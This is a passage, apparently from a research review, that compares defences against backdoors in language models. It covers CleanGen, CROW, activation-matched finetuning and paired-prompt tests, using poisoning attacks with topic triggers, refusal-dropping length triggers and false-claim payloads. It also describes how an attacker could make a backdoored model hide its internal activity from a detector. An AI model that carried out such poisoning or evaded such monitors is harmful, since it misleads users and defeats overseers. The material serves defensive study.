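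Iwahana and colleagues tested no topic or generation conditions. Their method seems promising against a backdoor that disables refusals when the user asks for brevity, because the payload is the same as in the table and the change in activity can be measured by adding the request to a query. It would be harder to use against a backdoor that slants answers on a topic. A question about Biden has no matching clean input whose activity could be subtracted, and if the defender had to plant hostility towards a particular person as the dummy, they would need to know whom the attacker had chosen.

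### Comparing the model with a trusted one

*CleanGen* (2024) introduced the token comparison that Liu and colleagues tested. The method doesn't change the suspect model's weights. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than a trusted reference model does, the reference model replaces that token. Suppose the threshold is a factor of 20. If a token has a probability of 0.6 in the suspect model and 0.01 in the reference model, the ratio is 60 and the token is replaced. If the reference probability is 0.2 instead, the ratio is only 3 and the token stays.

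According to *CleanGen*, the method works even if the reference model also has a backdoor. This can be true only if the two backdoors differ. If both models had learned to disparage the same politician from the same popular dataset, they would give the slanted words similar probabilities, and CleanGen would not flag them.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* tested the defences CROW and CleanGen against Virtual Prompt Injection and several other attacks, using Llama 2 7B and the topics of Biden, OpenAI and abortion. The attacker controls the training, so the share of poisoned examples ranged from 5% to 100%. Another model rated how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over topics and poisoning rates for the attacks meant to produce a negative slant. An unpoisoned model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU, where guessing would score 0.25.

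| Attack | Negativity, no defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW | MMLU after CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| The same, with the slant added after a normal answer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 2's own slanted answers | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Training to prefer slanted answers | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
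| Composite Backdoor Attack (inserted keys) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX (inserted keys) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The study concludes that semantic triggers are generally better than inserted keys at producing a negative slant. Most of the advantage comes from Virtual Prompt Injection, for which GPT-4 wrote the poisoned answers, while Llama 2 wrote those for the other attacks. Fine-tuning on Llama 2's own slanted answers, again with a topic as the trigger, had almost no effect as long as the training data contained some clean examples, with negativity between 0.11 and 0.17. It reached 0.24 to 0.58 only when every example was poisoned, which left the model no examples from which to learn to confine the slant to the topic. The comparison therefore reflects who wrote the poisoned answers more than the kind of trigger.

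Neither kind of trigger produced much positive bias. The lowest average negativity was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the unpoisoned model, which was already positive enough to leave little room to make it more so. The positive training answers also had a higher perplexity for Llama 2 than the negative ones, meaning they were less like what it would normally write. CROW sometimes overcorrected these attacks, leaving models trained to prefer positive answers with an average negativity of 0.19, higher than the unpoisoned model's.

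CROW barely changed the average for Virtual Prompt Injection, but it had opposite effects on different topics. When the slant followed a normal answer, negativity about abortion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, while negativity about Biden rose from 0.49 to about 0.58. Most of the models also lost some general knowledge after CROW was applied, and the worst affected did no better than guessing.

CleanGen removed the slant almost completely, although a slant should be harder to detect than a fixed sentence. The study's reference model was Llama 2 before it was poisoned, which made it ideal for detecting what the attacker had changed. Much of the output may also have come from the reference model. One model trained to prefer negative answers about Biden scored only 0.19 on MMLU without CleanGen and 0.47 with it, a score it could hardly have reached without the reference model's answers.

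According to the study, CleanGen's main overhead is keeping two models in memory. The experiments do not show whether CleanGen would preserve a skill that the suspect model has but the reference model lacks, or treat it as part of the attack.

### Natural phrases under the same defences

Li and colleagues' results for CleanGen are far less encouraging. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, then applied four defences. One payload recommends McDonald's, and the other claims that McDonald's is a famous AI company. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

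| Payload and trigger | No defence | Further fine-tuning | Pruning | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, rare word anywhere | 94.7 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 72.3 |
| Recommendation, rare word at the start | 98.7 | 78.7 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 79.8 |
| Recommendation, natural phrase | 96.3 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| False claim, rare word anywhere | 98.2 | 79.0 | 89.2 | 96.1 | 70.6 |
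| False claim, rare word at the start | 100.0 | 74.5 | 75.7 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| False claim, natural phrase | 98.3 | 68.8 | 78.5 | 90.2 | 93.1 |

Without a defence, the natural phrase worked about as often as the rare words did, so its advantage was only that it was harder to notice. Further fine-tuning and pruning also had similar effects on both kinds of trigger. Only CROW was consistently worse against the natural phrase, which fits the assumption behind it that a trigger disturbs the model's internal activity.

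Every figure in the table is above 60%, but those for the recommendation may overstate how well the backdoor survives. The natural trigger is "fast food", and an unpoisoned model asked about fast food would often mention McDonald's. Li and colleagues give no rate for such a model, so part of the remaining 70% or so may be normal behaviour. The false claim is better evidence that the backdoor survives, because an unpoisoned model would almost never make it, and no defence brought its rate below 64%.

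CleanGen's results vary widely. It stopped Liu and colleagues' emotional backdoor completely and removed the slants in Llama 2, but it left most of these attacks working. The use of a natural phrase as the trigger can't fully explain these failures, because CleanGen also failed when the trigger was a rare word, letting 96% of the false claims through. The choice of reference model and threshold may matter more than the kind of trigger. Li and colleagues suggest another reason, that the payloads are open-ended and have no fixed wording to catch.

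### Looking for the neighbourhood of a trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses a second model to locate a backdoor instead of suppressing it. The defender takes a public model that they believe to be clean and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, until its internal activity resembles the suspect model's. Few if any of these prompts meet the attacker's condition, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. The defender then scores other prompts by how much the two models disagree:

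s(x) = sum over layers l of (1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x)))

where h_l is the suspect model's activity and h′_l the copy's.

Of the methods in this section that need no knowledge of the payload, this one has been tested most thoroughly on semantic conditions. The researchers trained four models with such backdoors, including the ones triggered by Harry Potter fans and by policy questions from people with federal roles. Prompts that met the condition scored between 7 and 204 standard deviations above harmless prompts, compared with 0.5 to 3.7 for near-miss prompts.

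The defender doesn't have the triggering prompts, so in practice they would score a large, varied collection of prompts and read the highest-ranked ones. The blurred boundary of a semantic condition helps, because a plain question about Harry Potter scores high enough for the defender to know where to look, even though it doesn't produce the payload. A random string has no such neighbours, so the ranking is unlikely to reveal it unless the collection contains that exact string. This is one of the few ways in which a semantic condition is easier to find than a fixed token.

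The test collection had 518 groups of ten prompts, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That is likely if the trigger is Harry Potter, but less likely if it is an obscure company or a local dispute.

The method did less well on released models. Questions on topics politically sensitive in China scored 5.0 standard deviations above harmless ones for Qwen2.5, but only 0.9 for DeepSeek-7B, where no relevant group reached the top ten. Two independently trained chat models also differ in how they handle sensitive requests, so a high score doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

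An attacker who expects this defence could train the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to a clean model's. The researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. In the version that hid best, the group about Harry Potter dropped from first place to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggering prompts instead of all of them.

Hughes and colleagues tried a similar method with different backdoors. It prevented most of their models from learning to drop refusals, but a negative tone still appeared on about 68% of triggered inputs and 3% of others. These figures exclude the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training had ruined. The team did not run activation matching on its models, so we don't know whether it would have caught them.

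### Paired prompts and records of the data

A tester who sees only a model's answers can check a suspected condition by sending pairs of prompts that differ only in that condition. This is easy for generation conditions such as a length limit. The tester sends harmful requests with and without "in two sentences" and counts the refusals. After He and colleagues poisoned 5% of its training data, Llama-3-8B accepted 84% of harmful requests that had a length limit and fewer than 4% of those without one. Three pairs would have had a 99.6% chance of exposing the backdoor. There are perhaps a few dozen common requests about length, language, format and tone, so a developer could test all of them in an afternoon.

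Topic triggers need a carefully chosen comparison. The tester can swap Biden for another politician, but even a clean model doesn't describe all politicians in the same way, so the gap depends on who replaces him. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, 44.5% of the poisoned model's answers about Biden were negative, which is 43 points more than for Kamala Harris (1.5%) but only 8.5 points more than for Donald Trump (36%).

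A developer can solve this by asking the same questions of the model as it was before training on the suspect data. If N is the share of negative answers, the quantity to look at is

(N_Biden − N_other) after training − (N_Biden − N_other) before training

Clean Alpaca gave negative answers to 0% of the questions about Biden and Harris and 35.5% of those about Trump. Accounting for these rates gives a result of 43 points with Harris as the comparison and 44 with Trump, so the choice of comparison no longer matters much.

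Hughes and colleagues' test of the Musk backdoor partly follows this design, since it compares 60 prompts that name Musk with 100 that don't. CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 follows it more closely, because it kept the coding task the same and changed only the phrase about the customer. Its disputed Tibet result shows that a tester needs many answers when the effect is small.

The number of answers needed also grows with the number of topics. Detecting a slant as large as Yan and colleagues' on abortion takes about 50 answers from each of the two models, so testing 1,000 topics takes 100,000 answers. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of the topics would raise a false alarm, and the tester would have to retest the flagged topics with new questions. A large developer can easily run this many tests, but they only cover topics that somebody put on the list. The tester could find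 other candidates in the ranking from activation matching, or by searching the training data for people, companies and disputes that come up unusually often in one supplier's examples.

A record of where each training example came from helps a developer trace the cause of a positive result. Suppose the model has become hostile to one company. The developer can pull out every training example about that company, see who supplied them, train a copy of the model without that supplier's data and repeat the paired test. If the hostility disappears, that supplier's data was the source, although the supplier may have passed on poisoned examples without knowing it. Such examples may have passed through several collections, so the record has to name the original contributor as well as the dataset.
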